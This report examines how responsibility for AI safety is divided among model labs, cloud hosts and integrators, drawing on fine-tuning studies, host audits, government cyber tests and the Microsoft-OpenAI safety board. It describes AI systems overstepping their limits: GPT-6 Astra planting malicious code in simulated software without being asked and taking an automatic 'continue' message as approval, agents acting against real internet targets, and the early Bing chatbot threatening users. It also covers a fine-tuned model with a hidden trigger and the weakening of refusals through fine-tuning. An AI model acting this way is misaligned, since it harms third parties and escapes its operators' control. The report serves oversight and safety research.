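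The guidance is less clear about fine-tuning. In one passage, Microsoft shares responsibility for tuning with customers who build on its platform, but in another, those customers are solely responsible. A software firm could not tell for certain from the guidance who must retest a tuned model.

Microsoft's guidance also covers only two parties, Microsoft and its customer. In the clinical example, the customer is the software firm, and the hospital is that firm's customer. Microsoft expects its customer to train users, but the software firm can hardly require the hospital's doctors to take training. The guidance also has no column for the laboratory that developed the model. The overview describes Copilot as using OpenAI's models and does not mention Claude, which Copilot has offered since September 2025. A hospital that relied on the overview would not learn that a third company might be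 involved.

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) can cover more firms, with five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group whose founding members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, so its guide is independent of any one vendor but not of the industry. The framework's main principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result. Other parties may be responsible for doing the work or may support it.

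CoSAI illustrates this with a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection, an attack in which someone feeds the model text that overrides its instructions. The model's maker is responsible for how vulnerable the model was to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses, and the cloud company is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate. The application's developer is responsible for checking inputs and limiting what the chatbot could access. The organisation using it should have decided which data were sensitive and prepared for an incident. Each firm can then fix its own part without anyone first having to find a single firm to blame.

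The single-party principle becomes harder to keep as software acts more independently. CoSAI grades this independence from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, full autonomy. A tool that drafts documents for a person to approve is at level 2, and the application's developer is accountable for its behaviour. If the hospital lets the summariser file its notes automatically, with staff handling only the exceptions, the summariser reaches level 4, and the software firm shares accountability with the supplier of the agent platform. The hospital can therefore make the platform supplier accountable by changing one setting, and the supplier may not know about the change.

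### The same duties under a rule based on ability

Barrett and colleagues instead base responsibility on what each firm knows and can do. A firm that lacks the knowledge or skill for a task today may still have a duty to do it if it has the opportunity to learn.

For most duties in the clinical example, this rule leads to the same firm as CoSAI's layers.

| Duty | CoSAI's division by layer | Rule based on ability |
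|---|---|---|
| Test the original model for dangerous abilities | Laboratory accountable | Laboratory, which has the model and its training records |
| Secure the machines that run the model | Cloud company accountable | Cloud company, which controls them |
| Keep the summariser from opening the wrong patient's record | Software firm accountable, hospital shares the work | Software firm, with the hospital's knowledge of its records |
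| Train doctors to check summaries | Hospital accountable, software firm does the work | Mainly the hospital, which can require attendance |
| Test the model again after fine-tuning | Laboratory accountable, software firm does the work | Software firm, which holds the tuned model and the clinical data |

They disagree on the last row. Suppose the software firm tunes the model on notes that discuss drug overdoses matter-of-factly, and the tuned model then answers questions about lethal doses that the original refused. In CoSAI's table, the laboratory is accountable for fine-tuning, even if it has never seen the notes or the tuned model. If an OpenAI model runs on Foundry, Microsoft does not pass the prompts or answers to OpenAI, so OpenAI has little chance of noticing the change.

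Under the rule based on ability, the software firm has to run the test. Barrett and colleagues add that firms that substantially extend a model should consider following the guidance for original developers, because tuned models often have capabilities that the original lacked. The laboratory still has to supply information about known risks, and the software firm should tell the laboratory about serious incidents and near misses that could affect other customers. This division is more sensible here because it does not hold the laboratory responsible for a change it cannot see.

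CoSAI's guide could support the same result. It defines a model provider broadly enough to include a firm that significantly modifies a model for distribution, and it lists "domain-adapted" models among those a provider makes. The software firm could therefore count as the provider of its own tuned version. But the guide does not specify how much tuning is significant, and its table gives the application's developer a separate role in fine-tuning, so careful readers could disagree about which firm is the provider.

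CoSAI's table is much more reasonable if the laboratory runs the fine-tuning service, keeps the weights and can test each tuned model before the customer uses it. In that case, the rule based on ability would also give the laboratory a large share of the testing.

The rule based on ability has its own weakness, because firms must compare their skills with those of companies they may know little about, and each can claim that the other is better placed to act. Müller's clinical software firm, for instance, understood why the self-harm filter was wrong, but only Microsoft could change it. The rule seems to require Müller's firm to explain what its clinicians need and Microsoft to adjust the filter if the request is safe. The two firms would still have to agree on a deadline and on who decides.

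CoSAI's table is more definite about content filters. The laboratory is accountable, the organisation using the product does the work, and the cloud company only gives support. This division fits the present case poorly, because neither a laboratory nor a hospital could have changed the Azure filter that Müller complained about. A practical approach would be to establish which firm can do the task and then name it in the contract.

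### Checking whether firms follow their own rules

A published framework is good evidence of what a company has said it will do. Outsiders need test results, logs or an audit to check whether the company does it, and companies vary widely in how much of this evidence they provide.

Anthropic plans to have an outside party review about once a year whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. The review will not judge the outcomes. For example, it might confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer looked at a contract with a cloud company, but it would not assess whether the contract was safe. Microsoft relies on internal audit and oversight by its board, and executives make the final decision on release. Neither arrangement gives a hospital direct evidence about the product it uses on its wards.

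Details about partners are especially hard to check. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its publicly deployed models every three to six months, but it may remove information to meet contractual obligations to third parties. It promises to note each cut and, where possible, briefly explain it. The public might therefore learn that something is missing but not which safeguard a host has agreed to run.

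The rules can also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so a partner that planned its work around the old one might get no time to adjust. Anthropic keeps a public record of the changes, which lets outsiders see what it has dropped.

CoSAI asks for more evidence than either company's framework provides. For example, a model's maker should supply the results of attempts to make the model misbehave, and a cloud company should supply a summary of its security tests. CoSAI also says that firms should test the off switch for highly autonomous software every month or after each deployment. However, it leaves penalties for failure to law and contracts. For the tuned summariser, the hospital could ask the software firm for a dated test report that identifies the exact version its doctors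 are using, and make payment depend on receiving it.

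## Experiments on how a partner's configuration changes a model's safety

A test report shows how one version of a model behaved under one set of conditions, many of which the host and the integrator can later change. Researchers have studied the effects of such changes by starting with the same model and varying its fine-tuning, the company that runs it, its filters or its instructions. The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning. Studies of hosts mostly measure whether a model's answers differ rather than whether they are more dangerous. The UK government's best-known test of a model without its filters does not measure how much the filters contribute to safety.

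### Harmless training data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave a little more training on ordinary data to two models that refused most harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs questions about images with helpful answers. Each model went through the data once. Before and after this training, the researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got a 5.

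| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of fully harmful answers rose from 18 to 105. Deliberately harmful training data had a much larger effect, pushing GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of such answers above 90%. But a software firm that only wants better summaries is more likely to encounter the smaller effect, and less likely to test for it.

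Very little fine-tuning was enough. Alpaca has about 52,000 short examples, whereas Meta trained Llama-2 on two trillion tokens. The fine-tuning therefore used less than a hundred-thousandth of the original computing power, far below the EU's one-third threshold.

The firm that runs the training can limit the damage somewhat. For Llama-2, larger adjustments at each step and smaller batches of data generally made the model less safe. Qi and colleagues also mixed examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmfulness rate was 19.7% with 500 such examples and 22.1% with 1,000, both well above the model's original 5.5%.

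### Whether the effect persists

These models are now old, but the effect persists in newer ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems with a standard method made both substantially less safe, though again less so than training on harmful data did.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026) is closer to the clinical example. It tests medical safety in three-turn Japanese conversations, and compares two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with medical versions that another developer made from them. The medical versions had lower safety scores, falling from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion. The larger model started out safer but lost more, so a firm should not assume that a larger model will lose less safety when it is adapted.

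*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several medical models with the general models they were built from. UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. Overall, medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit. A software firm therefore can't assume that medical fine-tuning will make its own model more or less safe, and has to measure the effect.

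The percentages probably do not apply to the largest models of 2026. The models in *RefusalGuard* and *JMedEthicBench* have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. A developer that runs its own fine-tuning service may reduce the effect substantially through screening, but it would need to show this with a test, because the older GPT-3.5 result also came from such a service.

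According to *DataShield* (2026), harmless fine-tuning makes a model more willing to comply with requests in general, even though the model can still recognise harmful ones. If so, a test that asks the tuned summariser whether a request is dangerous would miss the problem, because the summariser could answer correctly and then do what the request asks.

The developer's original test may also be too general for a hospital, even before any fine-tuning. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and found that safety varied substantially even among safety-trained general-purpose models. Weak areas included poisoning, anaesthesia and drug misuse. Closed models did better on average, but not uniformly.

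Later training can also undo safeguards other than refusals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked at open biological models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found in October 2026 that this safeguard worked well but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

### The same model name on different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many cloud companies can offer the model under the same name but run it differently. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists some possible differences: an older version, a cheaper substitute, different software for producing the text, or a compressed copy. Compression, or quantisation, means storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and money but can change the model's answers.

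Gao and colleagues proposed a statistical check in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). A customer collects many answers to the same prompts from the company hosting a model and from a trusted copy of that model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights by more than chance would explain.

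This high proportion undermines the assumption that a developer's test report applies to every service with the same model name. It does not mean that the eleven services were unsafe, because a host might have compressed the model in a way that changes its choice of words but not its refusals.

Unofficial resellers are a worse case. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same check to eight offerings from three of them, using two sets of academic questions and two of harmful requests. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both gave answers to the academic questions that differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own service. Passing would not have proved the reseller honest, because the check covers only the sampled prompts.

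Newer methods have made these comparisons cheap. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit of OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of several competing hosts. The researchers questioned 104 services covering 14 open models. They compared each service with known profiles of 94 models, and with other hosts of the same model on the same day. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20, or about 7 cents per service, so a small software firm could afford to repeat it every week.

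A host can change a model later without announcing it, so there is a reason to repeat the test. *KBF* (2026) followed 16 models for 64 days in the spring of 2026. Of the eleven services suitable as a reference, one drifted. Its model, a large Qwen3.5, went from a 1.7% error rate against its own earlier answers to 7.8%. With eleven services, a result that strong would occur by chance about one time in five, but the researchers found the same shift on the model's official service, so it was probably real.

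*Token Arena* (2026) scores hosts out of 100 on how closely they match the developer's own service. A host counts as faithful at 99.5 or above and as "quantized or modified" below 95. Hosts that openly label a compressed version face no penalty. These cut-offs help buyers, but nobody has linked them to safety. A host that scores 94 might refuse exactly what the original refuses, while one that scores 99.6 might fail on the few prompts that matter most to a hospital.

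A host can also deliberately hide a substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers hosts that substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, or that serve the promised model when they suspect a test. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites work which found that checks based only on a model's answers don't reliably detect compressed models or partial substitution. An integrator should therefore ask the host to state the model's version and compression in the contract, and use simple checks to catch mistakes. Developers can also help by providing tools such as the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which checks how other companies run one family of open models.

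### What the filters contribute

Some refusals come from the service around the model. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sent 200 prompts to each of 16 models through OpenRouter and counted how often the service returned no text from the model, or stopped it on safety grounds. The share was 9.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, 3% for versions of Claude Opus 4.6, and zero for the open models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen. A customer who moves a model to a host without the service's filters may lose this protection. But the count doesn't measure how much protection the filters add, because the model might have refused the same prompts by itself.

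The UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra has a similar limit. OpenAI designed cyber classifiers to block hacking by this model before it starts. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) switched off these classifiers to see what the model would do without them. They gave it simulated hacking exercises in which it was allowed to attack certain systems, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything the model could reach, so no real system was at risk. The team wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times.

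GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in outside software in 29.2% of runs without being asked. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though it was tested in fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model could finish, so the true rates may be higher. But GPT-6 Astra's output often included comments that its surroundings might be simulated, and Souly and colleagues believe this may explain some of its behaviour.

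The classifiers were off for all the models, so the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% is a difference between models and does not show how much the classifiers help. With the classifiers on, GPT-6 Astra's rate might have fallen from 29.2% to 1%, a drop of about 28 percentage points, or only to 25%, a drop of about 4. The published figures are consistent with either. Souly and colleagues think the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but the test had no condition with the safeguards on.

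To measure the filter's effect, a tester would run GPT-6 Astra through the same scenarios once with the classifiers on and once with them off, keeping the instructions, tools and time limits the same. The difference in results is the filter's contribution for that model in those scenarios. The tester would need a fresh run each time, because replaying old transcripts through the classifier would show which steps it flags, but not whether the model would then stop or try something else.

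Such a test also needs many runs. If the model attacked in none of 50 independent runs with the filter on, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. With no attacks in 500 runs, that limit falls to 0.6%. Repeated runs of the same scenario give less information than independent ones, so the real limit would be higher.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to chat models. It tests eight models with and without several defences, including separate guard programs, using 100 prompts for each combination. The guards don't change anything they let through, so any extra refusals come from the guard. As the title suggests, a defence's own share of the refusals can be anything from none to nearly all. The tests also count refusals of harmless requests, which matters for a firm like Müller's, where Azure's filter blocked clinical notes.

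In AISI's newest test, reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had again disabled the safeguards. The network also had no human defenders, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Tests of this kind are a good guide to what is at stake if the safeguards fail, but they don't measure how often that happens.

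### Instructions and other settings

Souly and colleagues ran one comparison that isolates something a partner controls. They took the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks and added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks by GPT-6 Astra fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. An integrator can write such a sentence in a minute, but the remaining 8% rate is far too high for anything connected to a real network.

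The reply an agent gets when it asks a question may also affect how safely it acts. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and always received the same automatic message to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval. The message is a standard part of the testing software, and an integrator could easily leave something like it in a product.

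An earlier accident in its own tests had suggested to AISI that instructions matter a lot. In July 2026 it ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers off. Without the number of runs for each model, these counts do not show which was more dangerous. According to OpenAI, AISI had switched on internet access so that agents could download tools, but had not told them explicitly how they could use it. AISI regards this as a possible cause. Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems that summer, during a contractor's misconfigured tests.

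Minor settings can also affect safety. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeatedly gave four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters the same prompts while changing the random seed and the temperature, which controls how varied answers are. Decisions were unstable for between 6.7% and 12.0% of prompts, meaning that a model might refuse once and comply the next time. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that refusals were unstable in agents handling large amounts of text. AISI has also shown that agents can do more when testers raise the limit on their computing power, so a customer who sets a higher limit than the tester did may have a more capable model than the tester's report describes.

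### When to test again

After a partner changes something, a developer's report is still useful, mainly as a baseline. It can serve as one only if it states the version, compression, system prompt, filters, tools, temperature and computing budget, and how many times the testers ran each prompt. It should also give results with the filters on and off. OpenAI says in its launch document that it strengthened the protections for GPT-6 Astra because the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. A partner that can relax any of those protections needs to know how the model behaves without it. A developer worried about helping attackers could share these figures in confidence.

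Partners often change several things at once, and the combined effect isn't simply the sum of the separate effects. In an example with invented numbers, the original model complies with 5 of 100 harmful requests, a fine-tuned version complies with 30, and a filter blocks 80% of the harmful answers from either model. The table shows how many harmful answers reach the user.

| | Filter on | Filter off |
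|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 6 | 30 |

Fine-tuning alone adds 5 harmful answers and switching off the filter alone adds 4. A firm that tested each change separately would expect about 10 harmful answers with both changes in place, but it would get 30. The summariser in the clinical example could easily have this combination, a tuned model and no self-harm filter, even though each change looked modest on its own.

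Any fine-tuning should therefore prompt a new safety test, even if the data set is small and harmless. Microsoft's promise to reassess a model after "significant" fine-tuning is too loose if "significant" means a large amount of computing. A standard set of a few hundred harmful requests is a reasonable start. It would easily catch changes as large as those Qi and colleagues found, but it could miss a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because a simple count of refusals does not detect partial answers. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that 9 of 18 frontier models partly answered biology requests that could serve good or bad ends.

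The integrator should also retest when it removes or replaces a filter, moves to a new model version, gives the model a new tool or internet access, or rewrites the instructions that limit what an agent may do. Tests of an agent must include complete tasks, because chat questions won't show what it does after three failed attempts. After a change of host or compression, the integrator can start with the simpler comparison of answers, then run a safety test if the answers differ or if the use is as sensitive as a hospital's. Hosts can also change a model without notice, so the integrator should run the comparison on a schedule as well.

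The integrator is usually the firm that knows about these changes, and Qi and colleagues argue that it must invest in safety as seriously as the original developer did. But a retest by the integrator alone is unreliable if the integrator is acting in bad faith. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3% when the requests contained a hidden signal. A developer or host that offers fine-tuning to strangers therefore still has to monitor how they use the model after it has passed testing.

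## Microsoft and OpenAI: a joint safety board in practice

A safety test protects people only if someone can stop a release because of the result. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board to decide jointly whether a model was safe to release. Microsoft was OpenAI's cloud provider and biggest investor, and it built OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the Bing search engine. According to several accounts, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public in India without the board's approval, long before OpenAI released the model.

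### How the board was meant to work

Both companies described the board in October 2023, in answers to questions from the British government before a summit on AI safety. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023) describes capability thresholds that the two companies had defined together. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or before a company used it in a product. Staff prepared detailed documents for the board on how each company had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. The review also covered the search for abilities nobody had yet noticed.

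Microsoft then carried out a second review on its own, this time of the finished product, where it could add safeguards and measure whether they worked.

*OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023) says the board "approves decisions by either party" to deploy a model above the threshold, which is a stronger power than the review Microsoft described. On OpenAI's description, both companies needed the board's approval to deploy GPT-4, Microsoft in Bing and OpenAI in ChatGPT. The board had no say in whether to train a model.

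OpenAI also wrote that GPT-4 was the first deployment to qualify for review. Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Both statements can be true if the board reviewed other models after GPT-4 during 2023. If OpenAI is right, the India test involved the first model that the board had to approve.

In these descriptions, neither company gave the thresholds, named the board's members or explained how the board voted. The voting rule affects how much power each company has. If each company had three seats and approval needed four votes, either could block the other's product. If one company's chair could instead break a tie, that company could approve its own products over the other's objections.

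In August 2024, almost three years after the board's creation, two members of the US Congress who followed OpenAI closely still had to ask its chief executive, Sam Altman, for the threshold and the board's decision process (Warren and Trahan, 2024). They also asked who at OpenAI could veto a release, and when somebody else could overrule the veto.

### The test in India

The earliest trace of a Bing chatbot in India is a complaint that a user there posted on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The user wrote that a new chat mode in Bing had been rude. The chatbot had argued with the user, called itself "perfect and superior" and refused to accept feedback. The programmer Simon Willison found the thread three months later (Willison, 2023, *Items tagged bing*). The thread shows that Microsoft was testing a chatbot on the public in India and that the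 chatbot behaved badly, but not which model it used.

The claim that it was GPT-4 became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of a group of whistleblowers, raised it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* gave the claim little weight, describing it as his only specific complaint and noting that he was reporting what "some employees believed" and that Microsoft denied it.

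Microsoft then changed its answer and admitted that Bing had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had approved it, according to Warren and Trahan, who cite the New York Times. The admission is the best evidence that the test took place, because Microsoft had no reason to embarrass itself with a false one.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, later found that Altman had not told OpenAI's board of directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by Hagey. Windows Central, reporting on the Journal's investigation, describes the test as a major breach of confidence between the companies.

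In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to a summary in Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's directors, heard about it informally after a board meeting.

Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice against the test, unless more junior staff gave that advice or "leadership" here means the directors. If senior people at OpenAI knew of the plan, they could have objected through the joint board before any user in India saw the model. If they did not know, the board had no way of finding out what Microsoft was planning.

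Neither company has given a full public explanation. In its 2023 description of the board, OpenAI wrote that it had learned valuable lessons from the review of GPT-4, but it did not list them. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked Altman about his record, he replied that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff". This reply was about safety in general and did not dispute the account of what happened in India.

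The test probably did little direct harm. OpenAI's outside testers later found that GPT-4 was poor at building working cyberattacks and that early versions could not copy themselves and gather resources on their own. The chatbot seems to have been unpleasant for the users in India but not dangerous. But Microsoft could not have relied on those findings if the testers had not finished their work by November, and the same shortcut with a more capable model could do much more harm.

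### What OpenAI's directors and executives were told

The joint board's decisions did not always reach OpenAI's directors, who were supposed to oversee the company. According to Hagey, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

This story, often told as evidence against Altman, is also some evidence in favour of the joint board, which had evidently not approved everything that came before it. It may have rejected the other two enhancements or not reached them yet. Either way, a director had to find out for herself, because she did not receive the joint board's decisions in writing.

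Some of the people involved gave sworn evidence in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, reports that McCauley testified by video about why the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. She said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. In her view, OpenAI's structure only worked if the leadership kept the board informed.

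Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by a safety board. She said she did not think he had been telling the truth. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) calls the body an internal safety board, so Murati may not have meant the joint one.

Musk's lawyers also claimed at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. This may be the same episode. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was asked to assume that the claim was true, so his testimony is not evidence for it.

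These witnesses' accounts warrant some caution because McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman and left the board after he returned, and Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI. However, Murati's evidence was specific and given under oath. It suggests that Microsoft was not the only party able to bypass a safety board.

### The launch of Bing Chat

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, eleven weeks after the complaint from India, and began admitting users from a waiting list. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI had concerns about putting its early model into Bing and had warned Microsoft to be careful and to expect inaccurate or bizarre answers.

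In *Bing* (2023), written about a week after the announcement, Willison describes a demonstration full of errors. His headline quotes the chatbot telling a user that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. The chatbot also told people that it wanted to be human. Willison noticed that the chatbot in the Indian forum thread had misbehaved in the same ways. Microsoft's staff would have had more than two months' notice if they had read their own forum closely.

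Microsoft says that before launch it worked with OpenAI on extensive attempts to make the model misbehave, and that specialists then did the same with the Bing application over many rounds. Other people tested the chatbot without trying to break it, to find problems that might come up in ordinary use. So either the testers did not hold conversations like those that real users had, or Microsoft knew about the behaviour and decided it was acceptable during a limited preview.

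The second explanation fits what Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios that month: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the remark critically. Mehdi has a point, because some faults only appear when thousands of people use a product. But a company can admit a few thousand volunteers who know what they are testing, which the users in India apparently did not.

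On 17 February, ten days after the announcement, Microsoft introduced its main remedy, a limit of five exchanges per conversation and 50 per user per day. It later said such limits were a way to stop the chatbot from drifting during long conversations. GeekWire reports that Microsoft also made the chatbot less likely to argue with users. Willison, who got access after the changes, still found the "much-reduced" version very useful.

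### Which firm controlled each setting

For the first five weeks, the public did not know for certain which model Bing was using. Microsoft confirmed that it was GPT-4 only on 14 March, minutes after OpenAI announced the model. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023) reports that Mehdi said Bing ran on a version "customized for search". OpenAI also published its system card, a report on the model's tests and risks, in March, so anyone who wanted to judge Bing's safety in February had to do so without that report or confirmation of which model Bing used.

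| Setting | Firm in control |
|---|---|
| Training of GPT-4 and later updates to it | OpenAI |
| Customising GPT-4 for search | Unclear, though Microsoft announced it |
| Machines that ran the model | Microsoft |
| Instructions to the chatbot | Microsoft |
| Filters on Bing's answers | Microsoft |
| Ranking of search results | Microsoft, partly with its own models |
| Length of conversations | Microsoft |
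| Number of users admitted | Microsoft |
| Permission to launch | The joint board, according to OpenAI |

Microsoft controlled nearly everything that it changed after the launch. It could shorten the conversations without asking OpenAI to retrain GPT-4. This is an advantage of having one company run the whole product, because the company that receives the complaints can also act on them.

It is harder to establish which firm caused the bad behaviour. Willison suspected that Microsoft's written instructions controlled much of it, while OpenAI's warning suggests that the model itself was prone to strange answers. Shortening conversations helped, but that does not prove that their length was the original cause.

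There was also a dispute about whose model had written Bing's answers, because Bing used Microsoft's own Turing models as well as GPT-4. Peter Salin, the founder of an AI company, suggested that a Turing model usually gave the first answer, to save money, and that GPT-4 handled later questions. Jordi Ribas, who led Bing's engineering, denied that first answers were generally worse, according to The Decoder. He thought inaccurate answers were more likely when a user's first question gave too little context. A hospital that found a mistake in an answer could not have determined which of them was right.

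### Later agreements and the board today

Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI's safety promises two years before the companies created their joint board, which could in theory block a Microsoft product. In its charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and help it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence safely. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, made this promise his main safety demand during Microsoft's 2019 investment. According to his notes, as reported by Tech Brew, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had gained a veto over any such merger.

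After the leadership crisis of November 2023, Microsoft also received an observer's seat on OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the joint safety board. The seat let Microsoft attend meetings but not vote. Microsoft gave it up in July 2024, as Fortune (2024) reports, and wrote that it no longer needed the seat.

The joint safety board apparently survived this change. Three weeks later, on 31 July 2024, OpenAI told senators that the board would approve decisions to deploy models above a threshold, according to a letter that Warren and Trahan quote. Plaintiffs in a later lawsuit claim that Microsoft approved GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

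From then on, OpenAI's public descriptions of release decisions focus on its own bodies. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of its board of directors and oversee how the company develops and deploys models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees the decisions. Under Microsoft's current framework, its own executives make the final decision on release. Each company can therefore complete its published procedure without consulting the other.

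In October 2025, OpenAI restructured and signed a new agreement with Microsoft. According to the companies' joint announcement, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. This includes models that OpenAI builds after it reaches artificial general intelligence, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement does not define these guardrails or name anyone to decide whether they are appropriate, but it is a summary, and the contract may be more specific.

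The restructuring left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions that let the Safety and Security Committee require safeguards or halt a release. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign website, objects that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are meant to supervise. The committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but if Microsoft already holds a copy and has the right to use it, stopping Microsoft would depend on the contract between the two companies.

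It is not clear whether the joint board still operates. OpenAI's letter of July 2024 is good evidence that it was operating then, but both companies had warned in 2023 that its role might change. They may since have closed it, merged its work into their own reviews or kept it going quietly. A customer that uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft should not count on a joint review unless one of the companies confirms it in writing.

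### Whether the rule, its enforcement or unequal control failed

The rule might have been unclear. The public descriptions date from eleven months after the test in India, and the text that applied in 2022 is not public. Engineers often show a new feature to a small share of users and call it an experiment, so if the rule covered only a "release" or "deployment", Microsoft's staff could have believed that a small test did not count. But OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, which makes a misunderstanding less likely if the advice reached the people who ran it.

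A better rule would require approval before anyone outside the two companies uses the model, whether or not the companies consider that use a release. The same ambiguity could easily arise in the clinical example. A software firm that tries a new model on one ward for a week might not consider this a release, but the patients on that ward need the same protection as everyone else.

Enforcement was the more obvious weakness. As in the economic examples, a promise does little if there is no penalty for breaking it, and there is no public sign that Microsoft faced one. Bing Chat launched less than three months later, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in the same year. OpenAI could hardly have threatened to end the partnership over a small test, because it depended on Microsoft for computing power and much of its money.

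Enforcement was weak largely because of who controlled the model. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. If Microsoft already had GPT-4's weights in late 2022, it could run the test in its own search engine, on its own machines and without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI had no technical way to stop it even though it owned the model.

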